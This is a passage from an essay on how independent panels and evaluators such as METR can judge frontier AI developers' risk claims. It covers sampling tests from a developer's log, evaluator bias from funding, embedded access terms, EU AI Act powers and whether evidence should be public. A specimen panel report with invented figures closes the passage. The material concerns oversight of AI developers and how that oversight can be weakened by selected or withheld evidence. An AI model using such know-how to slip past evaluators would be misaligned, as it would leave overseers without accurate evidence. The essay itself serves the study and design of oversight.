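The log would be most useful if the panel could also choose tests from it. In the earlier example, a panel that saw one pass picked from ten tests should have put the chance that the model was hazardous at 28%. Suppose the panel now draws one of the other nine tests at random, and the developer has to show the result. The estimate falls to about 6% if the model passed that test and rises to about 75% if it failed. The randomly drawn test is far more informative than the pass the developer chose, and the developer would have to disclose only one more result instead of nine. The calculation assumes that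 the tests are independent. The draw works only if the log is complete, which someone with access to the developer's systems would have to check.

### Who hires the panel

Even a panel with a balanced packet may lean towards whoever hired it. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files for the risk of reoffending. The researchers led some experts to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence, and each expert met briefly with a lawyer from that side. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores.

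The difference was as large as 0.85 standard deviations on a checklist of psychopathic traits, which requires considerable judgment. It was smaller on a scale based mostly on facts such as age and previous convictions. Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe requires even more judgment than the checklist does. The larger difference is about the size of the average anchoring effect. However, the setting was adversarial, and a panel that a developer hires for an honest second opinion might feel less pressure to take the developer's side.

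IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not pay the evaluator METR, which refuses donations from AI companies and their staff. METR does, however, accept free model access and usage credits from developers. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, although Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) notes that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and there is still no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

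Under a pooled system, developers could pay into a fund, and a regulator or another third party could choose the panel. Members would then depend on the fund for their next invitation. That removes the most obvious incentive to please a developer, but evaluators would still depend on companies' goodwill. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that the need for good working relationships with companies affected the project's design. METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and it offered companies a "silent exit", a way to leave without public notice. A silent exit can introduce selection, since readers don't learn about a company that left because it disliked what the evaluator was finding.

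### What evaluators can now obtain

These procedures all depend on access, and the terms of that access have changed quickly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced employee-like access for a six-person METR team, which uses company equipment and office space. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues.

METR had set out its own approach to transparency a day earlier. In the 5 November assessment, this approach let Anthropic redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. The October terms limit redactions more tightly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication and can require redactions only within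 predefined categories, although it decides what falls within them. Сизов (2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture as examples in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, and adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

The European Commission can demand information from providers of general-purpose models, and evaluate the models itself, without the providers' agreement. Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act give it these powers, which it has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026.

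| | METR's November assessment | Anthropic's October terms | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Data and interviews, with some requests open to refusal | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams have | Documents on demand, and the model itself, if necessary including source code |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic could redact anything non-public | Anthropic can require redactions in set categories | The Commission must protect trade secrets |
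| Penalty for a misleading answer | None known | None known | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, so it could in principle give a panel legally backed access. But it can order an evaluation only to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when the documents it has obtained are insufficient. The Act covers models that a company places on the EU market and largely exempts research and testing before that point, so the Commission's power over an unreleased internal model is doubtful. METR's staff inside Anthropic may see more of such a model than the Commission could demand, but only while Anthropic agrees.

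Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said in October that reviewers need the right expertise and consistent methods as well as access, according to EconoTimes. She added that reproducing a test may require a model's weights, the numbers that define the model. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

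### Should the evidence be public?

Each of these arrangements gives evidence to a few trusted people. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of that evidence as possible. Cotra thinks developers' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, so outside investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence and let other scientists draw their own conclusions.

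Part of the argument for publication is that companies mostly learn about each other's safety methods from public documents, since sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. Publication would also involve scientists who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than a company's employees from faster progress. It would also let outsiders judge the evaluators, because a rigorous investigation is hard to tell from a friendly one when the evaluator publishes only a verdict.

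If the evidence were public, anyone could write the critic's packet, and a second panel could check the first panel's work. A developer would still select the evidence by choosing which tests to run. Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff time make full transparency impossible. METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic appeared about six weeks after the essay.

Anthropic redacted those details because they could help other developers go faster. That is a serious objection on safety grounds too, since faster progress at several companies could raise the risk. It also conflicts with Cotra's first point, because the public documents that spread safety methods would also spread research shortcuts. The objection is strongest for evidence about how AI speeds up research, and much weaker for the number of safeguard tests a developer ran or how many the model failed.

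Even confidential access carries a security risk. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key that gave paid access to public models. In May, others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. A panel of 20 people with their own laptops would be easier to attack. To reduce the risk, the panel could read the most sensitive items on the developer's equipment, as METR's team does, or two or three members could read them and tell the others how much the material had changed their estimates. The second option is easier to arrange, but the rest of the panel then has to trust those members.

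### A specimen report

A panel's report could show how much its estimate depended on the packet. In an invented example, 24 members read the same base rates and threat model and gave a starting estimate. The organiser then randomly assigned each member a packet written by the developer, a neutral author or a critic. Everyone gave a second estimate, saw the developer's figure and gave a third.

| Entry | Example |
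|---|---|
| Question | Probability that Model A causes more than a million deaths by the end of 2027 |
| Who chose and paid the panel | A regulator, from a pooled fund |
| Median after the shared material | 0.5% |
| Median before the developer's figure | 0.4% (members ranged from 0.02% to 6%) |
| The same median by packet | Developer's 0.1%, neutral 0.4%, critic's 1% |
| Developer's figure | 0.01% |
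| Median after the developer's figure | 0.2% (members ranged from 0.01% to 5%) |

Here the choice of author changed the estimate tenfold, while the developer's figure only halved it. If the starting estimates predicted the later ones well, eight readers per packet would be enough to detect a tenfold gap, but not to measure it precisely. Small panels could use two packets instead of three. METR set a precedent for reporting a change of view by publishing both versions of its March review, each with an appendix on the differences.

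The report would then list the material the panel knew about but did not see.

| Material not seen | How the panel knows it exists | Reason | Would the developer have withheld a favourable result too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of 9 of 12 safeguard tests | Developer's log | Security | Probably, since it withheld every test of this type |
| Training compute for Model A | The panel asked and the developer refused | Commercial | Probably |
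| Internal review of one incident | A footnote in the developer's report | None given | Unclear |
| Interviews with monitoring staff | The panel did not ask | Lack of time | Does not apply |

The third row should worry a reader most, because the developer has the review and gave no reason for keeping it back.
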